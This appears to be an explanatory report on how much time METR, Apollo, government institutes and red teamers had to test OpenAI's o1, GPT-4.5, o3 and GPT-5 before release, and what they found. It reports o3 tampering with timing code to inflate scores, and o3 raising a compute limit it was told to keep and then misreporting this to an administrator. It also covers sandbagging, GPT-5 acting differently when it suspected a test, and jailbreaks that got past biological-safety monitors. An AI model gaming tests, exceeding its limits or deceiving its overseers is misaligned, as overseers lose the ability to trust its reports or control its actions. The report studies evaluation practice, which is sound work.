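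## How much time did testers have with o1, and which version did they test?

OpenAI began releasing the o1 series four months after GPT-4o. These models were trained to reason, which let them try different approaches and correct their own mistakes. An early version, o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024 with o1-mini, a faster model that was good at coding. The full o1 followed on 5 December.

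OpenAI published more dates for the September launch than for the December one.

| Launch | Testers | What they tested | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Outside red teamers | Successive versions | Early August to mid-September |
| 12 September | METR | An early o1-preview | 26 August to 9 September |
| 12 September | METR | o1-mini | 28 August to 9 September |
| 12 September | METR | o1-preview | 3 to 9 September |
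| 5 December | Outside red teamers | Successive versions | October to early December |
| 5 December | METR | An earlier checkpoint of o1 | Dates not published |
| 5 December | US and UK institutes | A version without all the safeguards | "Limited period", dates not published |
| 5 December | OpenAI's staff (Preparedness evaluations) | A near-final o1 | Dates not published |

### METR's two weeks in September

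According to the system card that OpenAI (2024) published with o1-preview, METR had an early version for two weeks but had o1-preview itself for only five working days, from a Tuesday to the following Monday. OpenAI released the models three days after METR stopped testing.

METR tested the models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps. An agent needs a scaffold, a program that gives the model its task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. With METR's basic scaffold, both models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. But they seemed better than public models at making plans, suggesting corrections and writing code in a single step, so METR adapted the scaffold to have the o1 models advise other models. The resulting agents did about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the basic scaffold.

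METR also ran seven difficult tasks based on AI research, and the adapted o1-preview agent made real progress on two of them. The best public model did somewhat better, although problems with the speed of OpenAI's interface made the comparison imprecise.

After two weeks of testing, METR concluded that neither model exceeded the best public model it had evaluated. But it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities, because its own set-up was holding them back by an unknown amount. A little work on the scaffold had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

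The outside red teamers had about six weeks and covered areas including chemistry and other natural sciences, cybersecurity, attack planning and deception. Human testers wrote most of their jailbreaks against earlier versions, and OpenAI then ran the same prompts on o1-preview, which generally resisted them better. Rerunning old attacks shows whether later training has fixed known weaknesses, but it will not find new ones. Automated attacks, which repeatedly rewrote refused requests, were more successful. Against these, o1-preview resisted 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%.

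OpenAI's Preparedness evaluations also used a near-final version of o1-preview, but the company reported some of the differences between it and the final model. The near-final model solved 26.7% of the high-school-level hacking puzzles and 2.5% of the professional-level ones. The final model solved 43.0% at high-school level and 7.3% at professional level, nearly triple the earlier professional score. Neither solved any at university level, and OpenAI still rated the cyber risk low.

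The results also depended on the testing method. In its December system card, OpenAI (2024) reported that o1-preview, tested with an updated method, solved 50% of high-school-level puzzles, 25% of university-level ones and 16% of professional-level ones. OpenAI wrote that these results differed "slightly" from those in September, but the university-level score rose substantially, from zero to 25%. By December, the public had been using o1-preview for almost three months.

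### The government institutes' test of o1

The full o1 was red teamed for longer, about two months. Red teamers talked to o1 and GPT-4o side by side without knowing which was which. When at least one answer seemed unsafe, they judged o1 safer 60% of the time and GPT-4o safer 28% of the time. Apollo tested o1 separately and found that it sometimes schemed when its goal conflicted with its developers'.

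The American and British government institutes also tested o1 before its release and gave OpenAI their first findings. Their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered three areas: biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests. Staff began with practice tasks, checked the results for faults, and adjusted the prompts and software. They then ran the full set of tests, found more faults, and repeated the whole process.

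On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. It solved every challenge that any of the others had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had solved. On the easiest of the British institute's own hacking tasks, o1 solved 79%, while the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. On machine-learning problems from the US institute, o1 scored about the same as the best existing models. The US institute also found that o1, when given suitable software tools, came close to human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

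The version that the institutes tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release and made errors when it called tools and formatted its answers. Staff adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. In one British exercise with tools that might contain bugs, o1 completed 24% of the tasks, while the older o1-preview completed 73%. The institutes did not explain this gap, but trouble with tools is one possible cause.

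The British institute wrote that limited time and other constraints prevented it from assessing the "ceiling of capabilities for o1". It had tried only one agent design in its cyber tests and had not tailored it to individual tasks. Both institutes expected users to find techniques that would improve the model's performance, and said that a longer evaluation with more resources could reach clearer conclusions. They also said that their results did not indicate whether o1 was safe to release.

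The report is unclear about which version of o1 the institutes tested. In one place they describe it as a version "released on Dec 5, 2024", and elsewhere as an early version without the full safeguards. The date probably identifies the product, not the checkpoint they tested.

### METR's test of o1

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 and, as in September, got very different results with different scaffolds. With the basic one, o1 seemed to do worse than a public model. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having it choose from six options at each step. With these changes, o1 did about as well as people who had two hours for each attempt at a task. It also did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although METR had run Claude with only the basic scaffold. If METR had run out of time before making these changes, it would have reported that o1 was weaker than a public model.

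Even after the changes, METR judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, meaning that they came from the set-up or the model's unfamiliarity with it rather than a lack of underlying ability. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) advises evaluators to work through practice tasks repeatedly and fix the most important causes of failure. During the real test, they may repair spurious failures or count them as successes, but they must leave real ones alone. Each round of fixes takes time, because someone has to read what the agent did, decide why it failed, change the software and run the tasks again.

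If an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks and 70% of those failures are spurious, 42 may not reflect the model's ability. METR later cautioned that its definition of "spurious" was broad and that, with previous models, a small amount of effort could fix about half of such failures. Here that would be 21 tasks, which could raise the agent's score from 40 to as high as 61, though an agent that gets past one obstacle may still fail at the next.

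METR also did not know which tool-call formats OpenAI had used in training, or other details of the training that would have helped it understand what o1 could do. A model learns during training to call tools in a particular format. If the evaluator's scaffold expects a different format, the model may choose the right action and still fail because it has written the request incorrectly. OpenAI could probably have explained the formats in a short document. Without one, METR had to use some of its limited time to work around avoidable errors.

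A result like this is a lower bound on the model's ability, because an agent's failure shows only that the prompts and tools the evaluators tried did not work. No one can try every prompt, and after release many more people will be trying for much longer. To argue convincingly that a model cannot do something, evaluators need some advantage over its future users, such as a version that does not refuse requests or permission to train the model further. METR was instead testing an older version than the one the public would get.

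The checkpoint also solved a task that required working out the hidden rules of a complex environment by observing and experimenting, which METR had not seen any public model do. *Evaluation reports*, METR's dated list of its published work, dates the full o1 report to 31 January 2025, eight weeks after the model's release. METR's report on o1-preview had come out the day that model launched.

### Did the system card describe o1?

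When o1 came out, some readers noticed that it did worse than o1-preview on several of OpenAI's own tests. For example, o1 solved 13% of the university-level hacking puzzles, about half of o1-preview's score. An OpenAI employee who posts online as Roon explained that the company had run the Preparedness evaluations on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. He said the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

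Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected these exchanges and argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had not published a proper system card for o1, because it had tested a weaker model, labelled the results "o1" and released them beside a stronger one. He thought this defeated the purpose of the Preparedness Framework. He also objected that OpenAI had not made clear which results, if any, applied to o1 pro, a more capable version.

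OpenAI had disclosed part of this. In the December card, it described the model in its Preparedness evaluations as "near-final" and warned that the released version's exact scores might vary. But it gave no comparison with the final version for the cyber tests, whereas in September it had noted where the final o1-preview scored higher. It attributed o1's lower hacking scores largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. That fits Roon's explanation, but a reader of the card would have taken it as a weakness of the released o1.

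Roon gave two reasons for not updating the card: progress was so fast that OpenAI had to write these documents more often, and the evaluations were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. The second reason is actually an argument for updating the card, because an out-of-date score in a safety test can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

Mowshowitz's evidence that OpenAI tested an older checkpoint is strongest for the Preparedness evaluations, because both Roon and the card support it. It is weaker for the tests of refusals and jailbreaks, where he inferred the same thing partly because the scores had not improved, and OpenAI did not confirm it. On 11 December, he asked the company which parts of the card applied to the released models. He had received no substantive answer when he published two days later.

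He wrongly assumed from o1's strong performance that METR had tested the final model, and correcting that error helps his case. METR replied that it had not tested the released o1 or o1 pro, and pointed out that the system card had mentioned the earlier checkpoint.

The mismatch probably did not lead OpenAI to release a model that its rules would have blocked. OpenAI had rated o1 medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low risk for cyberattacks and autonomy. Mowshowitz suspected that better tests might have raised one of the low ratings to medium, which would still have allowed the release, and said a high rating would surprise him. He was more worried that the same mistakes would one day keep a model from getting the high rating it deserved. A company could cross one of its own thresholds without noticing if it tests a weaker checkpoint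 and treats the abilities it finds as the most the model can do, when they are only the least.

### Testing early and testing the final version

A long test of one version gives only partial assurance about another. How much carries over depends on what the test measured and what the developers changed afterward. A model's knowledge of biology probably changes little after the main training run, but its skill with tools, obedience to instructions and refusals can change quickly. More training to refuse could make the released model safer than the version the testers saw, while training it to be a better agent could make it more dangerous.

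Giving testers only the final version would solve this problem, but they would have very little time and would start too late to catch some risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that companies should test for dangerous abilities before their own staff begin using a model widely. Before any public launch, someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could act against its developers' wishes. An early checkpoint may be the right version to test for those risks.

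Evaluators could do the slow work on an early version, then repeat a smaller set of tests on the final one. By then they would already have a working scaffold and know which failures to look for. OpenAI's September comparison of two o1-preview versions shows that such a check can reveal a substantial change, even when the risk rating stays the same.

Outsiders usually cannot compare a model's results from before and after a company adds safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls on companies to report both. It examines o1 and three other models, but estimates the abilities of the versions without safeguards from a set of chemistry questions, because the researchers had no access to those versions.

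OpenAI kept the same arrangement with METR for its next large model, GPT-4.5. METR received an earlier checkpoint a week before the model's release in February 2025.

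## What was behind the 2025 reports that testing had shrunk to days?

On 11 April 2025, six weeks after GPT-4.5 came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its most powerful models from months to days. Other outlets quickly repeated the comparison, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). On 16 April, OpenAI released o3, a more capable reasoning model than o1, along with a smaller model, o4-mini.

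### What the eight people described

The newspaper had eight sources familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by the financial site Investing.com. A second summary, Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, has more on o3 and GPT-4. The claims concerned different testers and different models:

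- OpenAI had recently given both its own staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its models. Investing.com has one figure for both groups and does not tie it to a particular model.
- Some o3 testers would have less than a week if OpenAI released the model when the sources expected.
- GPT-4's testers had up to six months. A person who knew that work said it had turned up dangerous capabilities only after two months.

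The drop from six months to less than a week compares the longest testing period for one launch with what may be the shortest for another. OpenAI's last adversarial tests of GPT-4's launch version took a single Friday. Short tests also happened before 2025. The final Preparedness evaluations of GPT-4o took about a week in May 2024.

Windows Central blurred the claims further by adding the story of a launch party before testing and the quotation "We basically failed at the process", both from the Washington Post's report on GPT-4o a year earlier.

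The sources' complaint about the quality of testing does not depend on the exact number of days. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," said one person who was testing o3. That person called the faster schedule reckless and blamed it on demand for the model. The sources also said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

OpenAI's results support the view that the stakes were rising. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 and o3 the same kind of hacking puzzles, with 12 attempts at each. GPT-4.5 solved 2% of the professional-level puzzles in February, and o3 solved 59% in April. Much of that difference comes from o3's training to reason and use tools, which GPT-4.5 lacked, but o3's testers still had to examine a model that was far better at hacking.

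The claim about GPT-4's second month is the most useful one for judging short tests, because a tester with only a week would miss anything that takes two months to find. The claim is hard to check because neither summary identifies the capability. Experts working in 2022 also had few ready-made tests, so the same discovery might take much less time now.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter. It said that it needed less time because it had automated some of the tests, and that it had still tested its models for catastrophic risks and reduced those risks. Johannes Heidecke, then the head of safety systems, said OpenAI had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, according to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*.

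A former OpenAI technical staff member told the Financial Times that it was "bad practice" to test one version of a model and release another. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. That had not been true of o1-preview, whose final version solved almost three times as many professional-level hacking puzzles as the near-final version.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised a more specific problem about OpenAI's promise to test customised versions of its models. In such a test, staff train a model further on material they have assembled about a dangerous task, such as making a virus more transmissible, then measure how much help it can give. The result shows what a skilled, well-equipped person might get out of the model if they tried to misuse it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier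 AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that training on custom data gives a more reliable upper bound on a model's abilities than prompting alone.

These tests are expensive because they need special datasets and outside experts. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. In its safety report on o3-mini, a small reasoning model from earlier in 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve a biological task after such training, but gave no results for newer models.

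Adler praised OpenAI for having "set such a high bar", but said that if it wasn't keeping its promise, "the public deserves to know". OpenAI replied that no standard required this kind of training, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. The reply didn't address Adler's concern, which was about OpenAI's own commitment.

The o3 system card, which OpenAI published five days after the article, gives a partial answer. OpenAI wrote that it had used further training "where relevant", for instance to make a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse. The further training made a difference in at least one test, in which models had to find the errors in 108 laboratory protocols. Nineteen scientists with doctorates had a median score of 42% on the same test. Among the versions of o3 and o4-mini, only the helpful-only o3 with web access beat that score.

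But training a model to stop refusing does not teach it any virology, so testing a helpful-only version is a milder test than the one Adler described. The difference mattered more for o3 than for earlier models, because a stronger test is more likely to change the rating of a model close to the threshold. OpenAI rated o3 below its High threshold in biology, but warned that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

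### A week with GPT-4.5

The "just days" description fits METR's test of GPT-4.5. According to the system card that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 February, METR had an earlier checkpoint for seven days and ran "quick experiments" with a scaffold optimized for o1, a different kind of model.

METR expressed the result as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. GPT-4.5's time horizon was about 30 minutes.

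METR made better use of the week by checking OpenAI's results as well as running its own experiments. OpenAI shared and explained only some of its internal results, but both these and METR's experiments placed the model between GPT-4o and o1. METR thought this approach was promising. A week may well be enough to check whether a developer's figures are plausible, but it leaves little time to look for dangers the developer has not thought of.

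OpenAI also saved time on red teaming GPT-4.5 by reusing two sets of adversarial prompts from the red teaming of other recent products, instead of commissioning new human red teaming. On the first set, which covered topics such as extremism and self-harm, GPT-4.5 gave safe answers 51% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 63% for o1. On the second, which covered risky advice such as how to plan an attack, it gave safe answers 46% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for o1.

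OpenAI's reason was that models still failed these sets often enough to make them informative. That is partly sensible, since a model that fails half of an old list has plenty of known faults to fix. But the first set contained attacks people had developed against o3-mini, and neither set could reveal a weakness unique to GPT-4.5. OpenAI was promoting the model for its warmth and emotional intelligence, and said it was eager to see people use the model in ways the company might not have expected.

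OpenAI's staff had much longer than METR to test GPT-4.5. They ran automated Preparedness evaluations throughout its training, then a final round on the version that the company launched. If the Financial Times's sources meant that final round, "days" is plausible for staff too, but it leaves out the testing they did during training.

### GPT-4.1 without a system card

On Monday 14 April, three days after the article, OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family of models, which it said were better at programming than some of its existing models. It published no system card for them. A spokesperson told the technology site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to an extract on AllSides (2025). A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and OpenAI's position was that GPT-4.1 did not need a separate safety report.

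Less than seven weeks earlier, however, OpenAI had written in GPT-4.5's system card that the model was "not a frontier model" either. OpenAI still published a card for GPT-4.5, and METR and Apollo each tested it. Size is one possible reason for the different treatment, since OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest language model, but the company did not offer this explanation.

OpenAI may still have run the tests on GPT-4.1, but without a system card, outsiders don't know what staff tested, on which version or with what result, so they can't judge whether the time was enough. METR lists its evaluations in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, which has entries for GPT-4.5 and for o3 and o4-mini, but none for GPT-4.1.

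### Fifteen days or three weeks with o3?

Five days after the article, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, this time with a system card, where it wrote that METR's work "spanned 15 days". METR wrote that it had done the work "over only three weeks", in a passage miclchen quotes beside OpenAI's figure.

Three weeks contain fifteen working days, so both may be right, but neither organisation published the dates. METR might also have counted days it spent preparing or writing, and OpenAI might not have.

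| Launch | Testers | What they tested | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, 27 February | METR | An earlier checkpoint | 7 days |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February | OpenAI's staff | Versions throughout training, then the launched version | Not published |
| GPT-4.1, 14 April | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April | METR | Earlier checkpoints | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
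| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April | Apollo, Pattern Labs, US and UK institutes | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Not published |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April | OpenAI's staff | Versions throughout training, then launch candidates | Not published |

On either count, METR had more than "just days". Even if OpenAI meant calendar days and METR worked until the launch, METR must have started by 2 April, nine days before the article appeared. If both meant working days, METR started in late March.

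This doesn't refute the sources who described less than a week of testing. Outside assessors received launch candidates as well as early checkpoints, so a tester could have had the early versions for weeks and a launch candidate for only a few days. A tester complaining to a reporter would probably have mentioned the shorter period. The Financial Times may also have spoken to people from other groups, or to OpenAI's staff. The sources were at least right about the schedule. Before OpenAI had announced a release date, they told the newspaper that o3 might come out the following week.

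METR's own access did not shrink steadily either. It had o1-mini for 12 days and o1-preview for six in late summer 2024, GPT-4.5 for a week in February 2025, and o3 for 15 days or three weeks that spring. When METR published its report on o3, TechCrunch wrote about how little time METR had received. On 27 April, TechCrunch added a clarification that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time for o3 than for o1, according to a rewritten version of the article (All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*).

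The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. METR had about a quarter of that minimum for GPT-4.5 and, if the fifteen days were working days, three quarters for o3. OpenAI was not breaking the code, because it did not exist when either model launched.

Days are also a poor measure of effort. For biological risks, OpenAI reported about a thousand hours of red teaming, which 25 people working full time could finish in a week. The red teamers flagged 309 unsafe conversations, which OpenAI used to test a new program for blocking dangerous answers, and the program missed four of them. OpenAI noted that the test did not simulate attackers who change their approach after being blocked, and said it relied on human monitoring for those.

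### What METR found

METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, and o4-mini's at an hour and a quarter. Both did better than any other public model, and better than METR had projected from earlier trends. METR had updated its set of tasks, so these figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4.5's 30 minutes.

It also found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of all attempts by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The rate was much higher on some tasks. On one, o3 had to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip, and a program timed the result. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time.

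METR scored successful hacks as zero when it calculated the time horizon. An evaluator who relied on the raw scores would have recorded those five runs as excellent work. To avoid this, someone has to notice that a score is too good and work out how the model got it, which is hard to do in a hurry.

The finding also raised the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. If o3 would interfere with a test to raise its score, a model with a reason to look weak might do the same to lower its score. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but warned that it might not be visible there. Reliable detection would probably require studying the model's internal reasoning. In April 2026, a year after the launch, OpenAI added tests of this kind to the web version of the card. In these tests, monitoring programs judged a model's behaviour much better when they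 could read its reasoning than when they had only its actions.

METR concluded that its results did not indicate a significant catastrophic risk from o3, but it acknowledged the limits of its testing. According to a digest of the TechCrunch article (Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's*), METR had tested the model "in a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds, and it expected more work on elicitation to produce higher scores. METR takes no payment for these evaluations but depends on OpenAI and other companies for access to their models, so it has little to gain from exaggerating these limits.

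Apollo's results have more obvious gaps. It tested, among other things, how well o3 could sabotage another AI system when told to. It planned to give models up to five attempts at each test and report the best result. Because of "operational constraints", it allowed fewer attempts on some tests, sometimes only one, and got no results for certain o3 tests. Fewer attempts make a model look weaker on this measure, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts but only a 30% chance in one. Apollo did not explain the constraints, which could just as easily have been technical faults as a deadline. It described its assessment as a conservative lower bound.

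Even so, Apollo found that o3 was much better at sabotage than the earlier o3-mini, with an average score of 0.58 against 0.05. It also found that o3 and o4-mini deceived people in tasks that resembled ordinary work. In one, an agent was given 100 credits of computing time and told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator asked about the unusual usage, it said it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo thought such scheming was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, but warned of smaller harms, such as a model misleading its user about a mistake in code.

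More days before the launch would have helped with some of these limits. METR could have built better scaffolds, and Apollo might have completed its missing runs. METR's broader objection was that testing a model after it has finished training can support only limited assurances, however carefully evaluators do it. It wrote that testing before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself" and suggested that outsiders also test models during development and check for sandbagging.

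## Did GPT-5 get a longer test?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than four months after o3. METR got access four weeks before the release, its longest known lead time with an OpenAI model. But its evaluation of GPT-5 took about as long as its evaluation of o3. The bigger change was in how much OpenAI told METR about the model.

GPT-5 is several models under one name. In ChatGPT, a program called a router sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), outside testers focused on the reasoning model, so their results mostly apply to that model.

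### METR's four weeks

METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, according to miclchen's list. METR and OpenAI both say the evaluation lasted three weeks.

By METR's count, it spent no longer testing GPT-5 than it spent on o3. By OpenAI's figure of 15 days for o3, the GPT-5 test was about six days longer, if those were calendar days.

The period from 10 July to the day before the launch contained 20 working days, the minimum in the European Union's code of practice. METR shared its preliminary results on the seventeenth working day, and it is unclear whether it still had access after that. The gap was useful either way, because it gave OpenAI six days to consider the findings before the launch.

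### What OpenAI told METR

For some of its tests, METR could read GPT-5's reasoning traces, the text in which a reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. METR used a program based on o4-mini to check 789 runs for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging, and found no clear evidence. This addressed a weakness in the o3 evaluation, where METR had warned that sandbagging might not be visible in the model's outputs.

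The traces also revealed a new problem. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was taking. It correctly named the METR task in one run but guessed wrong in others.

METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions that only the developer could answer. OpenAI published a summary of its replies:

- It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
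- The abilities METR measured were in line with what OpenAI expected from the computing power it had used in training.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

These answers help because a low score may reflect the evaluator's set-up rather than the model, as METR had suspected with o1. An evaluator who can ask whether the developer gets much better results in-house may learn in a day what would otherwise take weeks of experiments, so the information can partly make up for limited testing time.

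METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, compared with an hour and a half for o3. The uncertainty was large, from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. METR was also confident that the model, not the set-up, was at fault in at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed.

METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to strategically mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to copy itself and survive outside its developers' control. It thought these conclusions would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. They were much firmer than the conclusions METR had reached about o1-preview.

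METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the evaluation "a big step forward" and credits both the traces and the checklist. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, as saying that increased access and better evaluation methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models", but she did not mention extra time.

The conclusion is weakened by its dependence on OpenAI's word. METR acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined its tests, but thought this unlikely, partly because it saw no sign of a sudden jump in ability in OpenAI's answers. When METR received similar answers about a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said it was assuming they were true and had not independently verified them.

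In its report on that model, METR also explained how OpenAI's review of assessors' publications worked in practice. The two organisations informally understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

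Even testing that starts four weeks before release may be too late for some risks. METR pointed out that if it had found a serious danger from theft or internal use of GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed.

### The other campaigns

OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to see whether GPT-5 would help someone plan a violent attack. They talked to GPT-5 and o3 side by side without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5 safer 65% of the time. OpenAI attributed the difference to how much detail the models gave and to a new training method called safe completions. Older models had learned either to answer a request or to refuse it, whereas GPT-5 learned to give as much help as it safely could, which might be a general answer without dangerous details.

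Two outside groups spent two weeks testing for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. They tested the whole of ChatGPT, including its connections to users' other accounts, and reported 47 findings. OpenAI considered ten of them notable, changed its safeguards before the release, and planned more work on the remaining risks. Two weeks was enough to find real faults and fix some of them, but the findings don't show how many more the groups would have found in a third week.

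Microsoft's red team spent "several weeks" testing successive checkpoints. More than 70 security and safety experts tested GPT-5 by hand, while software generated almost a million hostile conversations covering 18 kinds of harm. The team judged GPT-5 at least as safe as o3 in most of the critical areas, but found that it could improve at recognising and responding to people in mental or emotional distress. Microsoft invests in OpenAI and sells products based on its models, so its praise is weaker evidence than METR's would be, and its criticism is more credible.

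Apollo ran 26 evaluations, with limited access to the model's reasoning. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, half the rate of o3. But GPT-5 often reasoned about the purpose of the test, and this reasoning was less common in the runs where it acted covertly. This suggests that GPT-5 behaved better partly because of its reasoning about being tested. A longer evaluation of the same kind would produce more runs, but it would still be unclear how much of the good behavior depended on that reasoning.

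### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biological and chemical capability, which meant the model needed strong safeguards before release. The company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached that threshold. It described the model as still "on the cusp", as it had described o3, which it rated below High.

GPT-5's test results were also close to o3's. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, found the two models about equal, with GPT-5 slightly better on some tests and slightly worse on others. On a new OpenAI test about fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, GPT-5 scored one percentage point higher than o3. The change in rating therefore had little to do with GPT-5's scores. OpenAI called it a precaution, mainly to prepare for later updates that might be more capable. The company had made the same decision in July for ChatGPT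 agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user.

Because OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, it no longer needed to establish exactly how close the model was to the threshold. Instead, it had to show the Safety Advisory Group that its safeguards would work, and much of the outside testing focused on that question.

The safeguards had several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on biology that has both harmless and dangerous uses. A fast program flagged conversations about biology, and a second, reasoning model then checked whether the answers were safe to show. OpenAI also scanned conversations for users to ban. GPT-5 was the first model OpenAI treated as High that developers could build into their own software through its API, so OpenAI added a way for them to tell their users apart.

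Several groups tried to get through these layers:

- Nineteen biologists with doctorates spent ten days, and about 380 hours in total, looking for jailbreaks through the API. They reported 46. OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for making a biological weapon, and that the monitor would have blocked all three.
- FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week. It found partial weaknesses and a possible way past the monitors that badly degraded the model's answers.
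- Gray Swan, a company that runs a platform for attacking AI models, collected 28,367 attempts from its users, of which 277 succeeded against the model itself. OpenAI checked 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58. It considered the other two grading errors.

The UK AI Security Institute had the longest known testing window. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it began attacking the biological safeguards in May and continued through the GPT-5 launch. The institute's team met with OpenAI's about once a week. The institute could see prototypes of the safeguards and read the monitoring models' reasoning, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that testers could keep working. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed problems as the reports came in, and the institute tested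 again.

This resembles the early red teaming of GPT-4. OpenAI had not tied the collaboration to a single launch, and ChatGPT agent used the same safeguards as GPT-5, so the institute could start testing them before GPT-5 was ready. By the end, it needed sophisticated techniques to bypass the whole system, and developing them set off many warnings. But it found one jailbreak that got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card.

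OpenAI saved time elsewhere by not repeating its own tests of GPT-5's monitors, which were the same as ChatGPT agent's. In the earlier tests, the second monitor had caught 84% of the dangerous conversations in a deliberately difficult set. Reusing these results was reasonable insofar as the monitors were the same, but GPT-5's partial answers may have looked different from the ones in the old test set. The outside campaigns partly covered this gap by testing the monitors on GPT-5's own answers.

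Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company's biology tests in April, found a larger omission. OpenAI had not tested a version of GPT-5 trained to be as good as possible at dangerous biology. It had done so for two weaker models, released earlier in August, that anyone could download and modify, and it had the data to do the same for GPT-5. "They are just choosing not to," Adler wrote, in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-5s Are Alive*.

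OpenAI's decision not to run that test on GPT-5 is partly defensible. The test was more urgent for the downloadable models because outsiders could retrain them however they liked. OpenAI was also already applying the High safeguards to GPT-5, so a result just over the High threshold would have changed little. But the test would have shown how much depended on those safeguards. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI should at least run it before letting customers train GPT-5 further.

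| Testers | What they tested | Time |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Biological safeguards, including those of ChatGPT agent | May to August |
| METR | Ability to act autonomously | Three weeks, starting 10 July |
| Microsoft's red team | 18 kinds of harm | "Several weeks" |
| Two outside groups | Prompt injection | Two weeks |
| 19 biologists | Biological jailbreaks through the API | Ten days |
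| FAR.AI | Biological safeguards | One week |
| Apollo | Deception | Not published |
| SecureBio | Biological abilities | Not published |
| OpenAI's staff | Preparedness evaluations | Not published |

SecureBio's results label the ordinary version of GPT-5 "July 13" and the version that does not refuse requests "July 26". If these are the dates of the checkpoints, SecureBio had at most 12 days to test the second version before the launch, and that version best revealed what the model could do.

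### 5,000 hours or 9,000?

OpenAI says in its current GPT-5 system card that more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours red teaming the model. In the first days after the launch, CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) and *GPT-5s Are Alive* quoted the same sentence with "more than 9,000 hours". OpenAI must have changed the figure later. It did not mark this change, although it labelled a section that it added to the card in April 2026.

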